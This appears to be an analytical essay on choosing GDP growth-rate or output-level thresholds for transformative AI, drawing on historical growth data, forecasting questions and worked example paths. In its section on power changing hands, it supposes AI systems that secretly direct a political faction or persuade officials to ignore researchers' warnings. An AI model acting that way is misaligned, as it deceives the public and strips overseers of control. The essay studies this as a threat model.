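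Many of AI's new goods would never have appeared on the baseline path, so the level multiple can understate AI's benefits even if forecasters know that path exactly. Using fixed prices would not solve the problem. Trammell notes that if someone turned the oceans into orange juice, output at the old prices would rise enormously, even though the economy would not have grown in any meaningful sense.

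He still sees about a one-half chance that growth will at some point exceed ten times its current rate. His argument shows that slow measured growth would be weak evidence against a transformation, but it doesn't show that growth will be slow.

### Technologies that drop out of GDP

Adair Turner, a former chairman of Britain's financial regulator, draws a stronger conclusion in *AI will not supercharge GDP growth*, an opinion article in Gulf Times: "the more powerful a technology, the more rapidly it disappears from measured GDP." He imagines a drug that gives everyone a hundred years of perfect health by 2070. If automated factories powered by cheap fusion energy made it, the drug would cost almost nothing and so add almost nothing to measured world output.

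Turner cites the economist Martin Feldstein's observation that by 2017 smartphones had thousands of times the processing power of the largest computers of the 1960s, but telecommunications still made up about the same share of the economy. Turner adds that much of AI's use will cancel itself out. For example, if two opposing law firms both use AI to search every precedent, neither gains a lasting advantage.

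His argument applies better to a drug that is nearly free from the start than to a good that becomes cheap over time. With a chained index, a good adds less and less to growth as it becomes cheap, but its past contribution remains in the level of output. In the earlier example, computing ends up with only about 1 percent of spending, but the 21 percent gain remains. The drug never has a large share of spending, so it adds little to growth directly. Even then, perfect health would let people work for longer, and whatever they produced would count.

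Statisticians miss some of the value of new goods. Korinek and McKelvey cite a study by Jerry Hausman, who found that the United States overstated telephone price inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year because its price index left out cellular service. They also cite two studies, one by Chad Syverson and one by David Byrne and colleagues, who both concluded that such errors were real but too small to explain the slowdown in productivity growth since the early 2000s.

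Korinek and McKelvey accept that conclusion about the past but think AI may be different. Earlier digital technologies helped people work, so the size of those human activities limited the possible error. AI may instead replace people, which could make the errors much larger but could also make AI easier to see in GDP. Buyers would compare its price with a human wage instead of the price of last year's AI, so the price might stop falling so fast and the sector's growth would show up in total output.

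### What people gain from free AI services

Economists can also try to measure benefits directly by estimating consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimated it for AI chatbots by asking American users whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for a payment. Each person received one random offer between $1 and $500.

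The average user wanted $98 a month in July 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026. Multiplying by the number of users and by twelve months gives a surplus of $116 billion a year in 2025 and $172 billion in 2026. By comparison, the paper cites an estimate that these tools brought in $14.2 billion in consumer revenue worldwide in 2025. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026. Individual valuations had fallen slightly since March, so the increase came from new users.

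Collis, one of the economists on the project, had earlier estimated $97 billion for 2024. That estimate used the same average of $98 a month, so the increase from 2024 to 2025 is due only to more users.

A minority of enthusiasts accounts for most of the $172 billion surplus. The median user in March 2026 would have given up AI for $11.40 a month, and if everyone valued it at that amount, the surplus would be about $16 billion. The true average could also be higher than $124.50, because 12 percent of users refused even $500 and the calculation stops at that amount. The offers were hypothetical, and people may answer differently with real money at stake. Ruan adds that surveys like this take people's preferences as given, even if a product has manipulated those preferences.

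These figures support Turner's claim that much of AI's benefit is missing from GDP, but the missing amount is small compared with any threshold for transformative AI. A surplus of $183 billion is about 0.6 percent of American output, which is roughly $30 trillion a year. Adding the whole increase in the surplus since July 2025 to GDP would raise annual growth by about 0.2 percentage points.

Adding the surplus from AI alone would also be misleading, since people get surplus from coffee and other ordinary goods too. A more consistent approach is GDP-B, which expands GDP to include benefits (the "B"). Brynjolfsson (2025) explains that it treats a new product as if its price had fallen from the price at which nobody would buy it. This gives a lower bound on what the product adds to real growth. Trammell thinks a perfect survey of this kind would solve the problem of free new goods, but output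 would still depend on the route the economy took.

He suggests choosing a measure to fit the question. Energy use would show how fast people are using up physical resources, while a combination of interest rates and the value people place on reducing their risk of death could show how well off they are.

### Total or per person, world or national

Population growth accounts for roughly 1 point of the 3 percent yearly growth in gross world product. A threshold of ten times the current growth rate is therefore 30 percent a year if applied to total output, but about 20 percent if applied to output per person. Population also matters for level thresholds over long periods. If output rises tenfold in fifty years while the population grows by half, output per person rises 6.7-fold.

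The choice between total output and output per person matters especially for comparisons with the distant past. Trammell points out that before birth rates fell, world output grew mainly because the population grew, while recent growth has come mostly from higher living standards. A threshold for output per person would miss much of the earlier growth.

A national threshold can give an earlier signal than a global one. The United States produces about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates. If it grew by 30 percent a year and the rest of the world by 3 percent, world growth would be only about 10 percent at first and would take about seven years to reach 20 percent. If output is instead adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries, the American share is about 15 percent, and world growth would start at about 7 percent.

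National figures may also credit AI's output to the wrong country, because a company might train a model in one country, run it in a second and sell it in a third. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, list such cross-border inputs among the main gaps in current statistics. The 2025 revision of the international rules for national accounts recognizes AI as a separate kind of asset, but Coyle and Poquiz still expect signs of transformation to be hard to see. They recommend more detailed statistics on the tasks AI performs and the results people get from it.

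| Quantity | What it suits | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Gross world product, chained | Dating a worldwide rise in production | Gives little weight to goods that become nearly free; depends on the route the economy took |
| Output at fixed prices | Comparisons over a few years | Exaggerates growth in goods that have become much cheaper |
| National output | Early signs in a leading country | Can surge while world growth stays modest; may credit AI to the wrong country |
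| Output per person | Comparing periods with different population growth | Hides who receives the income; misses growth that comes from having more people |
| Consumption per person | Material living standards | Lags behind when investment rises; leaves out free services |
| Consumer surplus | Benefits of free or very cheap services | Depends on survey answers and on a minority with high valuations |
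| Quality-adjusted AI output | Growth in what the AI sector can produce | Can grow enormously with little effect on the wider economy |
| Energy use | The physical scale of the economy | Can fall when technology becomes more efficient |

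## Which kind of threshold better captures a transformation

A good threshold would include both the agricultural and industrial revolutions and exclude booms that left the world much as it was. Historical data allow a rough test. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *Maddison Project Database 2023* is the latest update of the economist Angus Maddison's estimates of output per person in past centuries. It covers 169 countries and runs to 2022. The early figures are uncertain, and some historians think Maddison's estimates for Asia before 1820 are too low by a factor of two.

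### The Industrial Revolution

English output per person grew by 0.13 percent a year between 1086 and 1700. British growth averaged 0.48 percent from 1700 to 1870, which includes the Industrial Revolution. Broadberry (2022) gives both figures in *British Economic Growth and Development* and calls the second "still not particularly fast". The second rate is less than four times the first, so Britain would not have met a tenfold growth-rate threshold during the Industrial Revolution. Growth averaged about 1.3 percent between 1870 and 2018, ten times the 1086–1700 rate, but the Industrial Revolution had begun about a century before 1870.

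A lower multiple would cause a different problem. A threshold of five times the old rate would count the aftermath of the Black Death as a transformation. The St. Louis Fed's *From Ye Olde Stagnation to Modern Growth in England* (2023) explains that after the plague killed a large part of the population in the fourteenth century, England produced a similar amount with fewer people, so output per person rose. It grew by 0.76 percent a year between the 1350s and the 1400s, slightly faster than the 0.74 percent that Broadberry reports for the first half of the nineteenth century.

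Total output easily distinguishes the two periods. It fell by 0.30 percent a year after the Black Death and rose by 2.08 percent a year in the early nineteenth century, more than nine times its average growth rate from the 1270s to 1700. Broadberry cites the economist Simon Kuznets, who held that the mark of modern growth was population and output per person rising together.

At the world level, the rate threshold does much better. In Maddison's estimates, world output per person grew by about 0.05 percent a year from 1500 to 1820 and by 0.54 percent a year from 1820 to 1870, just over ten times as fast. *The Maddison Project* (Groningen Growth and Development Centre, 2024) puts the increase from 1820 to 2020 at 1,271 percent, an average of about 1.3 percent a year. Someone with these data could have recognized the acceleration by 1870.

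A level threshold would have taken much longer to reach. The next table shows roughly when output per person reached two and ten times its starting value. Britain's starting point is 1766, the year closest to the usual starting date of 1760 that has an estimate. The world's is 1820, after which its growth picked up. The dates assume steady growth between estimates.

| | Twice the starting value | Ten times the starting value |
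|---|---|---|
| Britain, from 1766 | about 1869, after 103 years | about 1997, after 231 years |
| World, from 1820 | about 1903, after 83 years | about 2002, after 182 years |

These multiples include growth that would have happened anyway. If British output per person had kept growing by 0.13 percent a year after 1766, it would have been 39 percent higher by 2018. Actual output per person in 2018 was about 9.5 times that level, so by this measure Britain had not met a tenfold level threshold two and a half centuries after the revolution began.

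Growth never came close to 30 percent a year in either case. A fixed threshold of that size would exclude the Industrial Revolution, and only a threshold set as a multiple of past growth can include it. Davidson's threshold requires a similar tenfold acceleration, but from a much higher starting rate.

### The agricultural revolution

Farming allowed the same land to feed many more people, but it did little for the average person's income. The usual explanation comes from the economist Thomas Malthus. When better methods produced more food, the population grew until food per person fell back to about its earlier level. Maddison estimates that world output per person was $467 in 1990 prices in the year 1, when farming was already thousands of years old. For the poorest regions he uses $400, which is an assumption about bare subsistence, so the comparison reflects what historians believe about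 early incomes rather than measurements of them.

Medieval England shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Broadberry reports that the population grew 2.55-fold between 1086 and 1270, while output per person rose by only about 9 percent. Total output therefore rose about 2.8-fold with little benefit to the average person.

The agricultural revolution probably wouldn't meet any threshold for output per person, whether for growth rate or level, but it could meet one for total output. In a debate with the economist Matt Clancy, Besiroglu argued that farming societies probably grew much faster than the hunter-gatherers before them (Clancy and Besiroglu, in *The Great Inflection?*). Nobody knows the exact rates, but suppose that growth in total output rose from 0.005 to 0.05 percent a year. That increase would meet a tenfold growth-rate threshold immediately, but total output would take about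 5,100 years to reach ten times its baseline path.

Even with perfect statistics, no one could have noticed the change as it happened, because one bad harvest would have hidden decades of growth at 0.05 percent. In this case, whether the threshold uses total output or output per person matters more than whether it is a rate or a level.

### Recoveries, oil and catch-up growth

A growth-rate threshold can count a recovery as a transformation, as postwar Germany shows. In Maddison's estimates, German output per person grew by only 0.17 percent a year between 1913 and 1950, a period that included two world wars, and then by 5 percent a year until 1973. That thirtyfold increase in the growth rate was larger than the one the Industrial Revolution brought to the world. But most of the postwar growth returned output to its earlier trend. Output per person in 1973 was only 1.26 times what it would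 have been if the 1870–1913 trend had continued. A level threshold correctly excludes this case as long as its baseline starts from the prewar trend.

Japan's boom was larger than Germany's and harder to classify. *Long term economic growth rates* (freerangestats.info, 2026) describes a "particularly catastrophic" war, a strong recovery and then relative stagnation. Output per person grew by 8.1 percent a year between 1950 and 1973, about nine times the rate of the previous 37 years, and ended at 3.4 times the prewar trend. Japan would therefore just miss a tenfold rate threshold that Germany would pass, although Japan's economy changed far more.

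Guyana, a South American country of fewer than a million people, began pumping offshore oil in December 2019. The country's output grew by more than 30 percent in four of the next five years, fast enough to count as explosive growth if Davidson's threshold applied to single countries. By 2024 Guyana produced about 45 percent more per employed person than the United States, at constant prices and adjusted for the cost of living. But the oil industry used technology that already existed elsewhere, and part of the income went to foreign companies. A level threshold has the same problem, because growth that fast more than doubles output against any ordinary baseline within five years. Applying either threshold to gross world product solves the problem, because Guyana's boom barely affects the world total.

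China is the reverse case, a huge change in output level at moderate growth rates. In the Maddison Project's 2020 revision, Chinese output per person rose 8.7-fold between 1973 and 2018, an average of 4.9 percent a year. At 2 percent a year, it would have reached less than a third of its actual 2018 level. Total output grew by more than 10 percent in some years, but never by close to 30 percent. A threshold defined as a multiple of past growth doesn't work either, because Chinese output per person fell between 1820 and 1950 in Maddison's figures, and ten times a negative rate is not a useful threshold.

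Whether a threshold *should* count China depends on its purpose. China's growth changed how hundreds of millions of people lived and shifted the balance of power between countries. But China was largely adopting methods that richer countries already used, so its growth is weak evidence that the whole world could grow that fast.

The table compares the cases. The baseline is the earlier growth rate for Britain and the world, the 1870–1913 trend for Germany and Japan, and growth of 2 percent a year for China.

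| Case | Reaches 30% a year? | Reaches ten times the past rate? | Multiple of baseline output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agricultural revolution | No | Possibly, for total output | About 1 |
| Britain, 1700–1870 | No | No, 3.7 times | 1.8 by 1870 |
| World since 1820 | No | Yes, about 26 times | 12 by 2020 |
| Germany, 1950–73 | No | Yes, 30 times | 1.3 by 1973 |
| Japan, 1950–73 | No | No, 9 times | 3.4 by 1973 |
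| Guyana since 2020 | Yes | In its best years | More than 2 |
| China, 1973–2018 | No | No usable past rate | 3.6 by 2018 |

Neither kind of threshold gets every case right. A multiple of the past growth rate detects the two revolutions earliest, but a bad period beforehand can easily produce a false positive. A multiple of the output level is good at excluding recoveries and detecting catch-up growth, but it detects a slow revolution generations late. Only an oil boom meets the 30 percent threshold, which misses both revolutions.

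### Arguments for a rate threshold

A lasting rise in the growth rate suggests that the economy has begun to work in a new way. Trammell and Korinek similarly write that AI able to do all cognitive tasks could bring "a change in growth regimes" as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. A rate threshold tests directly for such a change, while a level threshold could be met by either a new regime or a single large gain.

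However, it can be hard to tell a new growth regime from a long boom. By 1973, Japan's output per person had grown about 8 percent a year for more than two decades. Extending that rate to 2008 would have given a prediction about 7.6 times the actual figure. Growth slowed as Japan caught up with the richest countries, and it averaged only 1.3 percent a year from 1989 to 2008.

Whether a technology starts a new growth regime also depends on the pattern of growth that economists treat as normal. Clancy, like Jones, sees almost no trace of electricity or computers in the steady American growth rate. The economist Thomas Philippon reaches a different conclusion by assuming that productivity normally rises by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) reports that he finds only one break in 130 years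 of American productivity data, around 1930, after factories had adopted electricity on a large scale. Electricity therefore began a new regime under his approach, whereas the usual approach implies that it only sustained the existing one.

Supporters of a rate threshold can also argue that growth at a high enough rate eventually reaches any output level. But a small rise in growth could take centuries to reach a given level, and fast growth may not last, as when Japan's boom ended after a few decades. Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth partly addresses this by requiring at least ten times the past century's growth rate for at least a decade.

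Clancy's reaction to that definition is probably the best argument for a rate threshold. He notes that output per person grew by about 2 percent a year over the twentieth century. Ten years at 20 percent would produce as much growth as about 90 years at 2 percent, since both multiply output roughly sixfold. He adds that 90 years was enough to get "from covered wagons to rocket ships".

If the economy grew by 20 percent a year instead of 2 percent, institutions would have to cope with the same amount of change in about a ninth of the time. Suppose a government needs five years to write a law and put it into effect. At 2 percent growth, the economy is about 10 percent larger by the time the law takes effect. At 20 percent, it is about two and a half times as large, and the industries the law was meant for may no longer exist. Schools, pension systems and courts would face the same difficulty.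 An output-level threshold without a deadline misses this difference, because both economies eventually reach it.

But institutions also influence the growth rate. Clancy lists many rules that could slow the use of AI, including clinical trials for drugs, planning permission for buildings and licenses for lawyers, doctors and plumbers. If these rules stay in place while AI improves quickly, growth could remain low just when the pressure to change them is greatest. Officials who relied on the growth rate might then conclude they had plenty of time. Besiroglu thinks the potential gains would create strong incentives to remove or evade such rules. If he is right, growth would pick up, but officials would get that warning only after the rules had begun to weaken.

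### Arguments for a level threshold

How people live depends on how much they have. Maddison puts average world output per person at $467 in the year 1 and $7,614 in 2008, both in 1990 prices. Annual growth of 2 percent would add about $9 to the first figure and $152 to the second. People at these two levels of output would live very differently despite the same growth rate. An OECD chapter on long-run incomes calls output per person "a crucial driver of economic well-being".

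A tenfold gain in world output per person from its 2008 level would give the average person about 2.4 times what the average American produced that year. This would be one of the largest improvements in material conditions in history, even if growth then returned to normal. A much smaller gain could matter too. Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, argues that a "mere simple doubling of productivity would be groundbreaking".

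A doubling can happen slowly enough to be much less disruptive, though, as Rinehart's own examples show. American electrification began in the 1890s and took about fifty years. The tractor spread through the Wheat Belt in the 1920s but took another twenty years to become common in the Corn Belt. If AI doubled productivity over fifty years, it would add about 1.4 percentage points to yearly growth. That would be a great achievement, but workers would have most of a career to adjust, and many young people would train for different jobs from their parents. A level threshold is therefore a much better guide to the eventual benefits of AI than to how disruptive it will be to reach them.

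The level of output also affects how much energy and material an economy uses. The historian Ian Morris, whom the Foundation for American Innovation quotes, considers a world economy that keeps growing by 3.5 percent a year for another century. It would reach about 30 times its present size without growing any faster than that. Morris argues that there are not enough of today's resources to make 30 times as many of today's goods, so "really, really profound things have to happen".

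His example supports a threshold based on the absolute level of output, but it is a problem for one based on a multiple of the baseline. If the baseline is itself 3.5 percent growth, a century of growth at that rate leaves output at exactly 1 times the baseline, however different the world has become. The multiple is therefore a good measure of what AI contributed, which is usually what a definition of transformative AI needs. It is a poor measure of how much society has changed, which someone planning for future energy demand needs to know.

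National power is a third reason to care about levels. A country with a larger economy can support a larger army and spend more on research, whether or not it is growing quickly. But power also depends on what rivals produce. British output per person rose by about half between 1870 and 1913, but US output per person overtook it. If AI raised every country's output tenfold, all would meet the threshold while their relative positions stayed the same. For questions about power, output relative to other countries is more useful than output relative to a baseline path.

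### When power changes hands before output moves

Both kinds of threshold assume that a transformation shows up in output at about the time it matters. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo rejects that assumption. He cares about what he calls the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and he thinks it could easily come years before growth in world output speeds up. His criticism is about growth rates, but it applies equally to output levels, since output has to grow before it can reach a higher level.

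Kokotajlo sees no obvious reason for faster growth and a point of no return to arrive together. Each would follow from possibly different AI abilities, after a delay of its own. Raising output across the world means designing products, testing them and building factories, and it requires AI that costs less than the workers it replaces. A political takeover might require much less. Kokotajlo imagines a single system that costs a million dollars a day to run and secretly directs a political faction. It would be far too expensive to replace office workers, but it could still be worth the price to someone who wanted power.

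He describes several other ways it could become too late to act before either threshold is met. An untrustworthy AI system might only need to persuade officials to ignore the few researchers warning about it. Rival superpowers might keep their best AI secret and off the market. People or AI systems might cause a catastrophe before anyone had used AI to speed up economic growth.

"Slow takeoff" means a gradual rise in AI's power, and one common test for it is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"*, a short forum post, suggests that governments might stop AI from changing fields such as housing and medicine. The world would then have very capable AI tools that did not make everybody rich.

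Kokotajlo also gives a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and he thinks it was already fairly clear which cultures would come to dominate the world. But world output was still roughly on its old trend. The Spaniard Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in only two years.

A commenter on the forum version, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, saw signs of change in the data by 1700, when world population growth had already risen from 0.09 to 0.18 percent a year. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, since growth would probably speed up there first, but he thought most of his points still held.

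National figures partly support his view. In Maddison's estimates, Dutch output per person nearly tripled between 1500 and 1700, so a threshold applied to the Netherlands might have given some warning. But Spain and Portugal, which built the first of these empires, grew by only about 0.13 and 0.15 percent a year, close to the English average from 1086 to 1700. Spanish output alone would have given no reason to expect the conquest of a continent.

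One precedent is not enough to tell how likely such a sequence is with AI. Kokotajlo accepts this, saying that his arguments are not conclusive and that faster growth could come first. Commercial uses of AI may well give an early signal, because there are many more ways to make money with AI than to seize power with it. He answers that faster growth might require machines to take over something like 30 percent of human tasks, and that AI able to do so much could probably also bring about a point of no return. The disagreement depends on this figure, which is a rough guess. If automating 5 percent of tasks were enough to raise growth noticeably, output would be a better warning sign than he expects.

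Supporters of economic thresholds reply, more practically, that output is concrete and easy to measure, so people can make predictions about it, check them and learn from their mistakes. Nobody could agree on the date of a point of no return, perhaps even long afterward. Kokotajlo would still prefer a definition that captures the right thing, even vaguely, to a precise one that doesn't, and he thinks the market value of leading AI projects is a considerably better measure than world output.

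His criticism is strongest against using an economic threshold as an alarm. It is much weaker against using one to forecast the economy itself, since forecasters can estimate when output will speed up without claiming that this is the most dangerous moment. It is also weaker against some definitions than others. As Kokotajlo quotes her, the researcher Ajeya Cotra defines transformative AI as software that would speed up world growth tenfold *if* people used it wherever it was profitable. AI could meet this definition before it spread through the economy, although nobody could confirm that from output figures.

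### Choosing a threshold by purpose

**Growth theorists** need a rate threshold because their central question is whether AI changes the long-run growth rate or only raises the level of output. The rate has to be an average over decades or a model's prediction, because recoveries like those of postwar Germany and Japan can greatly distort growth over shorter periods. A multiple of past growth is more informative than a fixed 30 percent if the past period was reasonably normal. To compare AI with the agricultural revolution, theorists should use total output rather than output per person, because that revolution mostly increased the population.

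**Policy preparation** also calls for a growth-rate threshold, but one measured over a much shorter period. Finance ministries and labor agencies need to know how quickly conditions are changing, because a tenfold gain in output over a century is far easier to handle than a doubling in five years. It makes sense to track growth in leading countries as well as the world, allowing for oil booms and recoveries. Officials worried about a loss of control or a change in who holds power should not wait for either threshold, since tests of AI capabilities and information about who controls the strongest systems could reveal those dangers before output growth changes.

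A level threshold is better suited to assessing welfare. The best starting point for judging whether AI has made people much better off is to compare consumption per person with the baseline path, with some account of how the gains are shared and of benefits that output figures omit. The growth rate at the time matters little, because people with ten times the consumption they would otherwise have had are no worse off if growth then returns to 2 percent.

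**Forecasting questions** need an answer that everyone can check. This usually favors a growth rate, which can be calculated from published output figures without estimating what would have happened without AI. An output level can work equally well if the question also sets a deadline. Clancy ended his debate with Besiroglu by proposing that they meet again once output per person had tripled, "whether that takes a few years or a few decades". Tripling would take six years at 20 percent annual growth and about 55 years at 2 percent. Both expect output per person to triple eventually, so the tripling alone would not settle their disagreement. They could instead bet on whether it happens within ten years, which would require average growth of 11.6 percent a year.

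## Writing a threshold and testing it on sample paths

A threshold that people will bet money on needs far more detail than a definition in an essay. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet the economist Benjamin Moll and one other that American output per person would grow by at least 15 percent within a year by the end of 2033. The condition itself takes one sentence. Most of the other terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) deal with data sources, revisions, rebounds, payment and disputes. Many of the same problems come up for anyone who writes a threshold, and it helps to settle them in this order:

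1. State the purpose. A written purpose helps a judge with cases that nobody foresaw. Caplan, in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, explains that Karnofsky wanted to capture extreme change of any kind, good or bad. That is why their terms count a halving of world output as well as a quadrupling.

2. Choose a rate, a level or a combination. Because a fast level effect can meet a short rate threshold, someone who cares only about lasting changes in growth needs a long period or a second check later on.

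3. Name the quantity and the data source. The MacAskill–Moll bet names a single series from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the American statistical agency, and counts only human beings in the population. If statisticians ever counted AI systems as people, measured output per person could fall while human incomes soared. A similar problem affects output itself. Caplan, an economist who will judge his own bet, has promised to include production that official figures might leave out, such as things that AI systems build in outer space for their own purposes. Erdil and Besiroglu note that if output excludes what AI systems consume, extra AI workers have to raise consumption per human, which may make explosive growth harder to reach. The price index matters too, especially over long periods.

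4. Fix the baseline path in advance. For the United States, Karger and colleagues report typical forecasts from government agencies and private forecasters of 2.0 percent growth a year in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run. Over 20 years these rates raise output by 49 and 40 percent, so the choice between them changes a tenfold target by only about 6 percent. Future official forecasts may already include gains from AI, so the terms should give the baseline as a number and not refer to whatever an agency publishes later.

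5. Set the size and the deadline. Davidson reports that Cotra puts the size at roughly 20 to 30 percent growth a year, which leaves it unclear whether 19 percent would count. The wording can also mislead. Caplan, in *Explosive Growth Bet*, agreed to a criterion of output above 130 percent of its previous peak, which is a 30 percent rise, and then asked how output was "supposed to more than double in a year". He may have been exaggerating, but "30 percent above the previous peak" is harder to misread. The terms should also cover near misses. If American growth comes out between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, MacAskill and Moll will rely on the agency's third estimate, and later revisions will not reopen a settled bet.

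6. Say how to judge AI's part in the change. MacAskill and Moll leave this out, so growth from any cause would settle their bet. Manifold's *Developed country GDP grows > 20% due to AI by 2030?*, from a prediction-market site, relies on analysis by bodies such as the OECD or on a consensus among economists, which may never form. Manifold's *Will AGI cause US nominal GDP to at least double* mentions a cause in its title, but its terms check only whether American output doubles in current dollars between 2025 and 2035. That takes 7.2 percent growth a year, so real growth of 3 percent and inflation of 4.1 percent would produce a "Yes" without any help from AI. A practical rule is to presume that AI caused the change unless a panel, named in advance, finds otherwise.

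7. Exclude rebounds. The usual method is to measure growth from the previous peak. At world level, a rebound of 30 percent would require an extraordinary disaster. Kose, Lee and Sugawara (2026), in *Global Economic Prospects*, describe the recovery from the pandemic as the strongest after any global recession since 1960, yet five years into it world output per person was only 10 percent above its 2019 level. The clause is still worth including, because AI might itself cause a disaster on a larger scale, and because single countries rebound more sharply than the world does.

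### Two thresholds on five paths

A simple way to check a draft is to run it on a few invented paths and see whether the results make sense. Take two thresholds:

- **R**: output grows by at least 30 percent in one year.
- **L**: output reaches ten times the baseline path within 20 years.

The baseline grows by 3 percent a year, and the 20 years begin when each path leaves the baseline.

**Path (a) is permanent growth of 30 percent a year.** It meets R in the first year. Output relative to the baseline rises by a factor of 1.30/1.03 = 1.262 each year, and 1.262^10 is about 10.3, so the path also meets L in the tenth year.

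**Path (b) is a tenfold jump spread evenly over 10 years.** The jump formula gives a yearly factor of 1.03 × 10^(1/10) = 1.297, or 29.7 percent growth. The path misses R by 0.3 percentage points but meets L in year 10.

**Path (c) spreads the same jump over 50 years.** Output grows 4.7 percent a year and reaches 10^(20/50) = 2.5 times the baseline after 20 years. The path therefore misses both thresholds, although it ends at the same multiple as path (b).

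**Path (d) is a permanent rise to 6 percent growth.** It misses both thresholds. Output is (1.06/1.03)^20 = 1.8 times the baseline after 20 years and would take about 80 years to reach ten times the baseline.

**In path (e), output falls to 60 percent of the baseline path and returns to it in two years.** During the recovery, output grows by a factor of 1.03 × (1/0.6)^(1/2) = 1.33 a year, or 33 percent. The path therefore meets R in both years, even though output only returns to baseline, but it does not meet L.

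The ten-year jump (b) is close to both thresholds. It would meet R if output rose 10.3-fold instead of tenfold, because growth would just reach 30 percent, and it would miss L if output rose only 9.9-fold. Small differences in wording also matter near a threshold. Path (a), at exactly 30 percent, meets a criterion of "at least 30 percent" but fails one of "more than 30 percent".

### Either, both or two labels

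A definition can combine the two thresholds in three ways. An "either" rule counts a path as transformative if it meets R or L, and a "both" rule counts it only if it meets both. A two-label scheme reports them separately, as a "rate transformation" and a "level transformation".

| Path | R | L | Either | Both | Two labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Permanent 30% growth | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rate and level |
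| (b) Tenfold over 10 years | No | Yes | Yes | No | Level |
| (c) Tenfold over 50 years | No | No | No | No | None |
| (d) Permanent 6% growth | No | No | No | No | None |
| (e) Fall and recovery | Yes | No | Yes | No | Rate |

The "either" rule counts the ten-year jump that R narrowly missed, but it also counts the recovery as a transformation. The "both" rule avoids that false alarm but rejects a tenfold rise in output. Which mistake is worse depends on the purpose. A government that wants early warning can tolerate some false alarms, while a company that promises to share its profits once AI has transformed the economy would probably want the economy to meet the stricter rule before it pays.

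Separate labels for "level transformation" and "rate transformation" prevent a different mistake, in which people agree that AI is "transformative" but mean different changes. Someone who expects path (b) can predict a level transformation without arguing over 0.3 percentage points. But the labels don't correct a flawed threshold, so the recovery is still labeled a "rate transformation".

Measuring growth from the previous peak fixes this. Suppose output is 100 before the disaster and the fall takes a year. Output drops to 61.8, which is 60 percent of 103, and then climbs to 82.2 and 109.3, only 9.3 percent above its previous peak. The "either" rule then gives the right answer for both the jump and the recovery.

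The recovery from a long enough slump could still satisfy the clause. If output stayed depressed and regained the baseline path only nine years after the peak, it would end 30.5 percent above that peak because the baseline had kept rising. A 15 percent threshold would fail if output regained the path after five years. Requiring output to be clearly above the baseline path as well would fix this, since a recovery only brings output back to that path.

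None of the three combinations detects the fifty-year jump (c). Extending L's deadline to 50 years would include it, but nobody would get an answer for half a century, and the result would depend heavily on the assumed baseline. A smaller multiple works better, because path (c) reaches twice the baseline after about 15 years, while permanent 6 percent growth (d) takes 24 years.

### How real forecasting questions treat the jump and the recovery

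Forecasters have been answering questions of this kind for years, many of them on the site Metaculus. The most common criterion is a 30 percent rise in output over its previous peak. Metaculus' *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020) compares output with "its highest level from any previous year". Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* uses the same criterion with a deadline of 2035, as does Caplan's bet with the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, with a deadline of 2043.

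Two Metaculus questions have no previous-peak clause in their titles. *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) is about growth of "at least 30.0% in any of the subsequent 15 years". *What will the maximum world real GDP growth in percentage points be* is about the highest growth in any year of this century.

Others set a lower threshold. On Metaculus, the user nostramus asks when, relative to the arrival of artificial general intelligence, world output will first be 25 percent higher than in every previous year. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risks included a question about output above 115 percent of the previous peak, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the institute. *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (WilliamKiely, 2020) sets a deadline of 2050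 for such a doubling, which requires average growth of 18.9 percent a year over the four years.

Level thresholds are rarer than growth-rate thresholds. The Manifold market *World GDP grows by an order of magnitude in 10 years?* requires output at the end of the decade to be ten times its starting value. Karnofsky wins his bet with Caplan if world output in any year up to 2044 is plausibly at least four times its 2024 value or at most half of it.

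The table shows how these terms apply to the ten-year jump and the recovery if each path begins when the question does. For the MacAskill–Moll bet, the table treats the paths as paths of American output per person.

| Question | (b) Tenfold over 10 years | (e) Fall and recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 130% of the previous peak | No, 29.7% above it | No, 9% above it |
| Manifold, the same before 2035 | No, unless one source reports slightly more | No |
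| Caplan and Barnett, the same by 2043 | No | No |
| Metaculus, 30.0% growth after human-level AI | No | Yes, as the title is worded |
| Metaculus, highest growth this century | 29.7% | 33.0%, as the title is worded |
| nostramus, 25% above every previous year | Yes | No |
| Hadshar, 115% of the previous peak | Yes | No |
| *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 15% above the previous peak | Yes | No |
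| WilliamKiely, doubling in four years | Yes, 2.8-fold | No, 1.9-fold from the lowest point |
| Manifold, ten times the starting value | Yes, 13.4 times | No |
| Caplan and Karnofsky, four times or half the 2024 value | Yes, in the sixth year | No, the lowest point is 62% |

The question about growth after human-level AI wrongly excludes a tenfold rise in output and wrongly counts a recovery from a catastrophe that cut output by two-fifths. The question about the century's highest growth would rank the recovery above the tenfold rise, but it has the advantage that its answer is a number, so a difference of 0.3 percentage points hardly affects a forecaster's score.

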